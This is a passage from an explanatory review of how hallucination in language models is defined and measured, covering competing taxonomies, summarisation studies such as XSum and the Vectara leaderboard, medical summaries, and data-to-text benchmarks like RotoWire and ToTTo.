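This scheme remains in use, and Yang and colleagues adopted it in 2026. Its main weakness is that the types overlap. The wrong origin of the Nile is both false and unfaithful, so two annotators could reasonably classify it differently. The scheme also uses "hallucination" very broadly. The reply about Paris is true and invents nothing, so "ignored the instruction" describes the problem better than "hallucinated".

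Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with ignorance. *HalluLens* defines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, in late 2024, when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it replies that they were in Tokyo in 2021, it is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination because the answer is consistent with the model's training data.

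They do count it as hallucination when a model praises the novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. They also count the answer "Paris" when a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they were held according to the document. That answer is true of the world but contradicts the input.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will invent fewer bookstores, but it needs newer information to learn who hosted the latest Olympics. A benchmark that mixes the two problems cannot show which remedy a model needs.

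Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that developers of most advanced models train on it, and ask about invented things to test what lies outside the data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends this as a "documented approximation", which is fair for a benchmark. But even with complete access to the data, there would be a deeper problem, because Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. A large collection of web pages supports many popular falsehoods, and a model could repeat all of them without hallucinating by this definition, which would be of little use to someone who wanted a true answer.

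### One pair of words, several meanings

Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung worked on both *HalluLens* and Ji and colleagues' survey, yet the two papers use "extrinsic" to mean different things. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that overlapping schemes coexist and calls for a common one. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use "extrinsic" for statements that are false about the real world. The table applies four of these usages to the summary that gave Juncker's correct title when the article did not.

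| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Juncker's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues, describing the older scheme | Conflicts with the source | Neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify it | Neither, since a knowledge base would confirm it |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks its support | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |
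| Yona and colleagues | Contradicts the source text | False about the real world | Neither |

Depending on the definition, the same correct title can be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or no hallucination at all. Readers should check both papers' definitions before comparing their rates of "extrinsic hallucination".

### Specifying the reference world

Liu and colleagues respond to this confusion with a definition that has blanks for each evaluator to fill in. It has four main parts:

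- a reference world *W*, which determines what counts as true (a document, a database, the rules and current position of a chess game, or facts about the real world)
- a view *V*, the part of that world that the model can see
- a conflict policy *P*, which settles which information prevails when sources disagree
- a truth function *T*, which marks each claim as true, false or unknown, given *W* and *P*

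The evaluator splits the output *y* into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. For an input *x*, the output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c*. This holds even when the model cannot see the relevant facts. For example, a model without access to the official records hallucinates if it names the wrong Nobel laureate from memory.

We can apply the definition to the Sherlock Holmes example, where the passage gives an address and the model's reply makes two claims, that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. The last column of the table shows the result for the answer most people would expect.

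| Reference world and policy | "Holmes is fictional" | "Holmes has no real address" | Does the reply hallucinate? | "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | unknown | false | yes | true |
| The passage and real-world facts; the passage prevails | true | false | yes | true |
| The passage and real-world facts; the facts prevail | true | true | no | false |

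The last two rows differ only in their conflict policy, which reverses the verdict. This is why the summarisation researcher and the question-answering researcher disagreed. Awkwardly, the policy in the last row would count the simple answer "221B Baker Street" as a hallucination. Writing out the policy is useful because an evaluator who saw this consequence would probably choose a different policy.

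Liu and colleagues say their definition covers the earlier ones, but it fits extrinsic hallucinations imperfectly. If the passage is the reference world, the status of the summary's added claim about Chinese vaccine trials is unknown, and Liu and colleagues do not want evaluators to treat unknown claims as hallucinations automatically. To call the claim a hallucination, as Ji and colleagues do, the evaluator would have to add a rule that anything the passage leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues come close to such a rule in their summarisation example, where they treat the article as a complete description of events.

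A more serious objection is that open questions have no complete reference to check against. A document or a chess position can be specified completely, but nobody can write down everything that is true about the world. Liu and colleagues accept this and suggest a limited, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. An evaluation would then measure agreement with that snapshot, and a model that was right where Wikipedia was wrong would be counted as hallucinating. They also concede that the choice of conflict policy can be subjective. Their framework makes two evaluations easier to compare, but it offers no way to tell which one uses the better reference world.

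The formula also doesn't match its explanation. Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from a model's wrong internal picture of the world, not cases where the model is unsure but has learnt in training to sound confident. But the formula depends only on the output, so it can't distinguish a bluff from a sincere mistake when both contain the same false claim.

### Counting only confident errors

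Yona and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for incorrect information that a model delivers without suitable qualification. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and replies that it may have been Haruki Murakami, but that it isn't sure. Yona and colleagues call this reply a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues leave vague hedges like this outside their framework, unless the model gives a checkable probability.

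Yona and colleagues begin their argument with a dilemma. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. If every error is a hallucination, the model can avoid the 40% that are wrong only by withholding the whole group, including the correct majority. It could keep the correct answers if it could tell which ones were wrong, but they doubt that models can do this reliably. Hedging lets the user have all the answers with a warning.

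The hedge has to match the model's own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues measure this for each assertion *A* in a response:

- confidence: conf(*A*) = 1 − the share of repeated answers to the same question that contradict *A*
- decisiveness: dec(*A*) = the probability that a reader would give to *A*, judging only by how the response is worded
- faithfulness of the response = 1 − the average of |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)| over its assertions

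For example, suppose a model is asked ten times when Barack Obama was born, and four of the answers contradict "1961". Its confidence in 1961 is 0.6. If it states the year in a way that readers take as certain, the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6. If it says that 1961 is likely but not certain, and readers take this to mean about 60%, the score is 1. On a version of this measure adjusted for how often models are confident, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. "Faithfulness" here means agreement with the model's internal state, not with the source or the facts.

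The proposal is attractive because people already judge advice this way. Yona and colleagues give the example of trusting a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess. But a definition based on confidence is easy to exploit. A developer could add "I might be mistaken" to every answer and report a hallucination rate near zero without making any answer more accurate. Yona and colleagues recognise that uniform hedging is uninformative, and their faithfulness score would detect it. But that score is a separate measure, so a hallucination rate under their definition means little unless the score is reported too.

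Hedging also leaves the underlying error in place. Liu and colleagues give the example of a software agent whose internal picture of a web page is missing the "Submit" button. If the agent reports uncertainty about how to proceed, it avoids a false statement but still fails at the task. Yona and colleagues agree that models need more knowledge as well as better hedging. They also accept that models will still give the same wrong answer every time to some questions. Such an answer is a hallucination even though its confident wording matches the model's internal state.

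Yona and colleagues developed their definition for short factual questions answered from memory, and it transfers poorly to tasks with a source. Suppose a summariser reads that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and writes that they "may have" approved it in 2021. The hedge makes the sentence less misleading, but the summary would still give readers the wrong year when the correct one was in the document.

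## What happens in summarisation?

A program can summarise a document by extraction or by abstraction. An extractive system scores the document's sentences for importance and copies the highest-scoring ones. An abstractive system can use words that the document does not contain, so it can shorten a long sentence, merge several into one or choose a plainer word. It can also write a name, date or cause that appears nowhere in the document.

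Many abstractive systems still copy a good deal from the source document. *FEQA* (2020) sorted summary sentences by how much they copied and found that factual errors became more frequent as copying decreased.

A summary made only of sentences copied from the source contains no invented text, but it can still mislead. In a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, one sentence begins "He beat London Assembly Member Andrew Boff" and another names Labour's Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival. If an extractive system put the sentence about Khan directly before the "He beat" sentence, readers would think that Khan had beaten Boff. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) investigates unfaithfulness in extractive summaries.

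### Hallucinations in one-sentence news summaries

The Goldsmith article is an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a large 2020 study in which Maynez and colleagues had people count hallucinations in summaries. They used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, which Cao and colleagues also used for their figures. Each summary is the introduction the journalist wrote to go above the article, so a system can rarely match it by copying a sentence from the text below.

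The study compared four systems, all trained on XSum:

- PTGen, a recurrent network that can either copy a word from the article or choose one from its vocabulary
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics
- TranS2S, a transformer (the design behind today's large language models) that started from random weights
- BertS2S, a transformer that started from the weights of BERT, a model pretrained on general text

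Maynez and colleagues left out a fifth system, based on GPT, because it scored badly on automatic metrics. They took the other four systems' summaries of 500 random test articles and added the journalists' own sentences, which made 2,500 summaries.

Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article. They marked every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. A summary counted towards the totals only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true.

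| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

All the figures are shares of 500 summaries, and some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination. In PTGen's summary of the Goldsmith article, the candidate became "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and had been elected mayor. TranS2S's summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it rearranges people and offices that the article mentions. BertS2S's summary correctly stated that Zac Goldsmith would contest the election.

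Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, while Cao and colleagues found that about half of hallucinated entities were true. The two studies counted different things. Cao and colleagues checked one entity at a time, in summaries by a different model. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators found everything in it correct, so the 90% is not the share of added facts that were wrong. For example, the GPT-based system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, which the article does not do, but the whole summary counted as false because it also invented a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin".

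The last row of the table shows that the journalists' sentences contained unsupported material about as often as the machines' did. An introductory sentence often gives background, such as a year, that is missing from the article below it. The researchers presumed these additions were true and did not check them. A few counted as intrinsic hallucinations under their rules, as when an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president separately and the journalist writes "President Obama".

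Training on such sentences teaches a system to add things, as it did with BART, but it doesn't explain the intrinsic hallucinations in the table. These occurred in 17–20% of the systems' summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate, and look like failures to understand the article.

Pretraining helped slightly. BertS2S had the highest share of faithful summaries, at 26.9%, against 24.7% for PTGen. PTGen had extrinsic hallucinations in slightly fewer summaries than BertS2S, but its unsupported spans were longer, totalling 12,075 words across all annotations compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

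### Kinds of error

A developer cannot tell from the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" whether a system confuses people, dates or the order of events. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided errors into seven types. Their examples use the vaccine passage from Ji and colleagues' survey. In that passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014, and scientists sequence the virus's DNA before they run clinical trials.

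| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | A sentence about the Ebola vaccine, then "They say" with no earlier mention of any scientists |
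| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists run successful trials and then sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | The article doesn't contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Three crowd workers judged each sentence of 2,250 summaries that earlier systems had written for 250 XSum articles and 250 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries averaged three sentences. By majority vote, 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries contained at least one error. The most common error in the XSum summaries was information from outside the article, followed by wrong entities. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the most common errors were wrong entities and faulty references between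 sentences.

Maynez and colleagues had expected the problem in XSum to appear elsewhere too, because they thought longer summaries would be harder for a system. It appeared at less than half the rate, and copying is probably the main reason for the difference. The pointer-generator network, the same design as PTGen, often reproduces whole sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 26% of its summaries of them contained an error. On XSum, where copying seldom works, more than 96% did.

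Pretrained systems did better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Errors appeared in 23% of summaries by BertSum, a system built on BERT, and 27% of BART's, compared with 74% of the oldest system's. The improvement came from fewer mistakes within single statements, so faulty links and references between sentences made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The breakdown by error type is less certain than the totals, because when all three workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, they agreed only moderately on the type of error (kappa = 0.39).

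Newer models rarely make grammatical errors, the last type in the table. *HALoGEN* (2025) applied the table's categories to summaries by large language models and found few of them, but wrong entities and relations were still common. Smaller models made most of the 17 extrinsic errors in the sample, and one of these models, OLMo 7B Instruct, made 11.

Summaries of conversations need further error categories because they have to report who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) includes labels for attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, distorting a speaker's viewpoint and putting the turns in the wrong order.

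### Newer models and harder documents

Large language models usually aren't fine-tuned on BBC introductions, so they are less likely to add background. The company Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked such models since 2023. Its original leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mainly CNN and Daily Mail news, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. Over time, the best models' scores became too close to tell the models apart.

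In November 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. They range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. Its own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

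In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara doesn't explain why strong reasoning models did worse than a small, cheap one. The reasoning models may draw more conclusions from what they read, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are sensible. Rates rose with article length and were higher for complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device, than for simple ones.

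The hallucination rates were also much higher than on the old leaderboard. The harder articles are the obvious explanation, but Vectara changed the prompt at the same time and may also have changed the detector, since the two outside descriptions list different versions of it.

The detector is a weak point. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors such as HHEM struggle on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models in which people marked the hallucinations, so a difference of a point or two between models on the leaderboard may mean little. The poster proposes FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is first given a few annotated summaries of the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) uses FaithJudge for a new leaderboard that also covers question answering and data-to-text, so its overall score does not measure summarisation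 alone.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had human readers compare summaries by newer models with summaries by people. Earlier work had reported fewer hallucinations in language models' summaries than in human reference texts, but they suspected that its method was unfair to people, because checking a summary only against its source penalises the true background that human writers add on purpose.

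One study compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five datasets, which included very long documents, sets of several documents and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's summaries scored higher than the human ones on coherence, which may be why raters asked only for an overall preference have often favoured models in other studies.

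The suspicion about method was partly right. When automatic tools checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on only one dataset, SciNews, where the instructions invite writers to explain technical terms. Their scores recovered once the tools could look claims up elsewhere. This is a milder form of the XSum problem. The ratings do not give a hallucination rate, though, because a gap of 0.17 on a five-point scale could come from a few serious errors or many trivial ones.

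*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that hallucinations in long summaries concentrate towards the end. It tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and government reports. Someone who checks only the first paragraph of a long summary will therefore tend to overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

Whole books are even harder to summarise faithfully. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), all six models hallucinated frequently when summarising book-length texts. Summary sentences that matched none of the book's key facts were especially unreliable. GPT-4o was the most faithful of the six, and model size alone did not predict how the others ranked.

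### Medical summaries

Some of the most careful human checking has been in medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

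This rate is far below Vectara's figures, partly because it is measured per sentence. If a note has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower the figure, but the per-note rate still matters because a doctor signs the whole note.

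*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* shows how the hallucination rate depends on the unit counted. A language model turned transcripts of nurses' speech into structured records, and an automatic metric measured unsupported content. On average 2.35% of a record was hallucinated, but 8.56% of the 327 records contained at least one hallucination. When the transcripts came from an off-the-shelf speech recogniser instead of a person, the two figures rose to 8.98% and 20%. In many of those cases, the language model may have faithfully reproduced errors in the transcript.

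Other medical studies found much higher rates. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of an operation that removes a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Errors about the side of the body made up 45% of the hallucinations, and errors about which vessel was reopened made up another 31%. The researchers suggest that the models combine terms for sides and vessel segments incorrectly because the reports repeat so many similar ones.

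Many medical hallucinations are closer to guesses than to plain errors. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of 31 calls about patients with heart attacks. In one call, the physicians mentioned a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis, and the summary added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The raters marked this as a hallucination because the physicians had not named the disorder.

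On several occasions, the same summaries reported a drug as given when the referring physician had said it was under consideration or ready to give. This mistake was rarer but looks more dangerous. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

Judgements of harm vary as much as the rates. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 visits and concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This may be consistent with Asgari and colleagues' 44%, since a low average can include a minority of serious errors.

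Some studies score summaries for faithfulness instead of reporting a hallucination rate. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55, while the accuracy of numbers and other facts averaged 2.29. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how far another reader would have agreed.

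### Comparing rates from different tests

Measured error rates can differ widely even for the same kind of system on the same dataset. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 73.1% of BertS2S's XSum summaries and 75.3% of the pointer-generator network's. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 83% of summaries from the first kind of system and more than 96% from the second. Maynez and colleagues required three annotators to agree about a particular word, while Pagnoni and colleagues accepted a majority verdict on a sentence and also counted sentences too garbled to understand. The two studies also sampled different articles. The gap between the systems was about 2 percentage points in the first study and at least 13 in the second, so the choice of rule can affect both the totals and the comparison between systems.

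For GPT-5, a more recent model, Ding and colleagues classed 6% of summary sentences as clearly unfaithful, while Vectara reports a rate above 10%. Ding and colleagues' figure is based on human judgements of individual sentences, whereas Vectara used a detector to score whole summaries of different documents. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, and averaging them would not give a meaningful rate.

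For the same reason, the difference between Vectara's 3–14% and the 73–79% on XSum doesn't measure how much summarisation has improved since 2020. The older systems had learnt to write BBC introductions, including details that weren't in the article, while Vectara tells newer models to add nothing. Some of the improvement is surely real, but to measure it, old and new systems would have to summarise the same documents, with the same instructions where they can follow them, and the same people would have to check the results.

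## What happens when text is generated from data?

Data-to-text systems turn records into prose. They can write a forecast from weather readings, a product description from a list of specifications or a match report from a table of scores. Ji and colleagues illustrate hallucination in this task with a basketball game, for which the data include these figures:

| Team | Wins | Losses | Points | Shots made (%) |
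|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston Rockets | 18 | 5 | 108 | 44 |
| Denver Nuggets | 10 | 13 | 96 | 38 |

Giving Houston's record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, because the table gives the number of wins but not their order.

### How strict a check can be

Each cell in a table gives the value of one property of one thing, such as the 108 points Houston scored. A reader can look up any claim of this form without interpreting a speaker's tone or working out what a pronoun refers to. The claims that Houston won by 12 points or shot better than Denver need a calculation, but they also follow from the figures with certainty. A checker can therefore apply the entailment test more strictly in data-to-text than in the other tasks.

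Even when the source is data, it isn't always clear whether the wording is accurate. Readers might disagree about whether 44% counts as "nearly half its shots", or how large a margin makes "a comfortable win". A record of 18 wins and 5 losses seems to support "Houston is in excellent form", but Houston could have lost the five games before this one.

A checker also has to know what a table covers. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a table of awards for the film *Bird* and wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film at the Sudbury Film Festival. The table listed only *Bird*'s awards, so it could not support any comparison with other films.

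### Basketball reports and the trouble with copying

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a dataset that pairs the statistics from each of about 4,900 professional basketball games with a report by a professional writer. Each game has 628 records and the reports average 337 words, so a writer has to leave most of the data out.

They compared several neural networks with a simple template, which put names and numbers into fixed sentences. The networks could copy values from the data as well as choose words from a vocabulary. At each step, the probability of the next word combined the two routes:

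P(word) = P(copy) × P(word | copy) + P(generate) × P(word | generate)

Copying makes it more likely that a number comes from the table, but the network can still attach it to the wrong team. In its report on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, the network gave both teams the same win-loss record and wrote that the Rockets had managed to "out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49". It also wrote that the Rockets won in front of their home crowd, although the report began with a Utah victory in Salt Lake City. Wiseman and colleagues call the home crowd a hallucination and suppose that it appeared simply because the language model assigned the phrase a high probability.

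To check many reports automatically, the researchers trained a second program to find pairs of names and values in a text and predict what each value measured. From a sentence about the Miami Heat scoring 95, it would extract the team, the number and the label "points", which they could compare with the data. On the test games, 71.8% of the facts it extracted from the best network's reports matched a record, compared with 99.3% for the template. But the network scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human-written text, with 14.5 to the template's 6.8.

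The template was less accurate than its 99.3% score. Its last sentence always said that one team would play next at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other away against the Bulls, whatever the real schedule was. The checking program looked for statistics, so it could not catch these errors. It also missed about 40% of the facts it should have found.

Human reports also contained errors. Crowd workers compared sentences with the statistics and counted an average of 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in the professional reports, compared with 1.48 for the network that copied best and 2.31 for the weakest. Some of the 0.70 probably reflects mistakes by the crowd workers, but the writers made mistakes too. In one example from Wiseman and colleagues, the report gives the losing team 42% shooting and 34 rebounds, while the table lists 43% and 33.

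The exact scores should be read with some caution. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, report that Wiseman and colleagues corrected a bug in how they had built the dataset, and that the code for the automatic scores had another bug. After correcting the scoring bug, Puduppully and colleagues still treated the template as the gold standard for accurate facts, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentages.

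### When the reference text goes beyond the data

Wiseman and colleagues also collected 10,900 game reports written by fans. Every network did badly on them, presumably because the fans often wrote about things that were not in the statistics. This mismatch, where the training text includes information that its source does not, is called source-reference divergence. A network trained on such text learns to add information that is not in the source, as the summarisers trained on BBC introductions did.

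The same problem affects WikiBio, a much larger dataset with about 728,000 examples. Each one pairs the box of facts from a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence. Editors did not write that sentence to describe the box, and Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found that it often contains information the box lacks.

This makes the opening sentence a poor standard for scoring a system. Suppose a box lists a woman's name, birth year and occupation as a painter, while the article calls her "a Canadian painter". A system that writes "a painter" is as specific as the data allow, but a score based on overlap with the reference text penalises it for omitting "Canadian".

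Dhingra and colleagues designed a score called PARENT to correct for this. It compares the output with both the reference text and the table, using n-grams, which are short runs of words:

- precision *P*: the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference text or have support in the table
- recall *R*: how much the output includes of the table and of the parts of the reference text that the table supports
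- score for one text: *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The final score is the average of *F* over all the texts. PARENT doesn't penalise a system for omitting "Canadian", which the table does not support, but it still gives credit for guessing the word, because it is in the reference text. PARENT therefore tolerates some extrinsic hallucinations. A later variant, PARENT-T, which Ji and colleagues also describe, ignores the reference text and compares the output only with the table. Neither version is well suited to catching errors like those in the Utah report, because matching words can show that a number is in the table but not that the text assigns it to the right team.

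Another response was to improve the reference texts. For *ToTTo* (2020), Parikh and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and had annotators remove whatever the accompanying table did not support. They also highlighted the cells that each sentence should describe. Because these cells define what the text has to include, a checker can look for omissions as well as additions. The dataset has 120,000 training examples, according to *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020).

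Cleaning the sentences did not remove every mismatch, because the inputs also have faults. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that these faults are frequent, and cites earlier work noting that the cells a sentence describes are not always highlighted. If an annotator forgot to highlight a cell, the sentence again contains a fact that is in the full table but not in the system's input.

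### Marking the errors one by one

Automatic scores can't be trusted until someone has compared them with careful human checking. Thomson and Reiter (2020) proposed a standard for this checking in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, and developed it on basketball reports. They had annotators mark each error in a text and assign it to a category, such as a wrong name or a wrong number, whereas many earlier evaluations asked people to rate the text's accuracy on a scale.

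A developer can't tell what to fix from a rating of 3 out of 5, and two people can give that rating for different reasons. If errors are marked in the text, researchers can count them and dispute them individually. Marking errors is slow and expensive, though, and Thomson and Reiter encouraged others to find cheaper techniques that agree with it. *Generation Challenges* (2021) reports a competition to mark errors automatically, with texts in which crowd workers had marked them.

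### Large language models on fresh data

The old datasets were a poor test of large language models, whose pretraining data might have included the reference texts. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by collecting new records from public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. The records covered weather, mobile phones, ice hockey games, health statistics and general facts from the database Wikidata. They used 100 test inputs of each kind and no reference texts.

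Three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and the closed model GPT-3.5 wrote a text for each input. Crowd workers then marked errors in these texts, using a simplified version of Thomson and Reiter's method with four error categories. The researchers illustrate the categories with the Nokia 3310, a phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a 320 × 240 pixel display.

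| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Contradicts the data | The display is 320 × 320 |
| Not checkable | The data cannot settle it | The phone is produced in Finland |
| Misleading | Gives a wrong impression in context | It is available in black |
| Other | Style, grammar, repetition or irrelevance | The data seem to give only partial information |

The first two categories correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. GPT-4 marked the same texts with similar instructions, so each model has two counts.

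| Model | Texts with an error (people) | Texts with an error (GPT-4) | Errors per text (people) | Errors per text (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 94.0% | 3.18 | 3.90 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 93.0% | 3.85 | 4.12 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 89.4% | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 1.39 | 2.42 |

The texts were fluent, and style problems were rare. People found contradictions in about half of the open models' texts and uncheckable statements in 42–57% of them. GPT-4 found contradictions in about 80% and uncheckable statements in 25–45%, so the relative frequency of the two kinds of hallucination depended partly on whether people or GPT-4 checked the texts.

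The errors also depended on the data. Wikidata inputs were short, and the models padded them out. By one count, these texts had an average of 1.01 uncheckable statements and 0.11 contradictions. Forecasts were the hardest, with more than eight errors each on average. A forecast has to condense five days of readings into a paragraph, which gives a model many chances to pick the wrong value or misdescribe a trend.

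Some errors in the pilot tests had simple causes. When the data had no units, the models guessed them, which is risky for a wind speed that could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. When Kasner and Dušek added a sample text to the prompt to show the desired style, the models used names from the sample in their descriptions of unrelated data. The researchers added the missing units and dropped the sample before the main test, so the error rates in the table come from a setup that avoided these two problems.

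### Have newer models changed the picture?

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tests newer models on the same 500 inputs, again without examples or extra training. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, marked errors in the same four categories. The table gives the average number of errors per text for GPT-4.1 and three sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

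| Data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Ice hockey | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| Mobile phones | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Health statistics | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 2.11 |
| Weather | 0.76 | 2.53 | 3.37 | 6.10 |
| Average | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 2.31 |

Qwen3-8B is about the same size as the open models of 2024, but it averages 1.32 errors, well below the 3.6 to 4.1 that GPT-4 counted for them. A different judge counted Qwen3-8B's errors, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller. In 2024 GPT-4 marked more errors than people did, but even the human counts for the older models, 2.6 to 3.9, are about two to three times Qwen3-8B's. The change of judge is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

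LLM judges seem better at ranking systems than at measuring how good each one is. In a human check of 240 texts, Song and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's system scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the annotators'. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) compared human and LLM grading in a competition on English and Spanish data-to-text. The rankings usually matched, but the LLMs tended to give higher marks. GPT-4 had been harsher than people when it marked individual errors, so an LLM judge may be biased in either direction.

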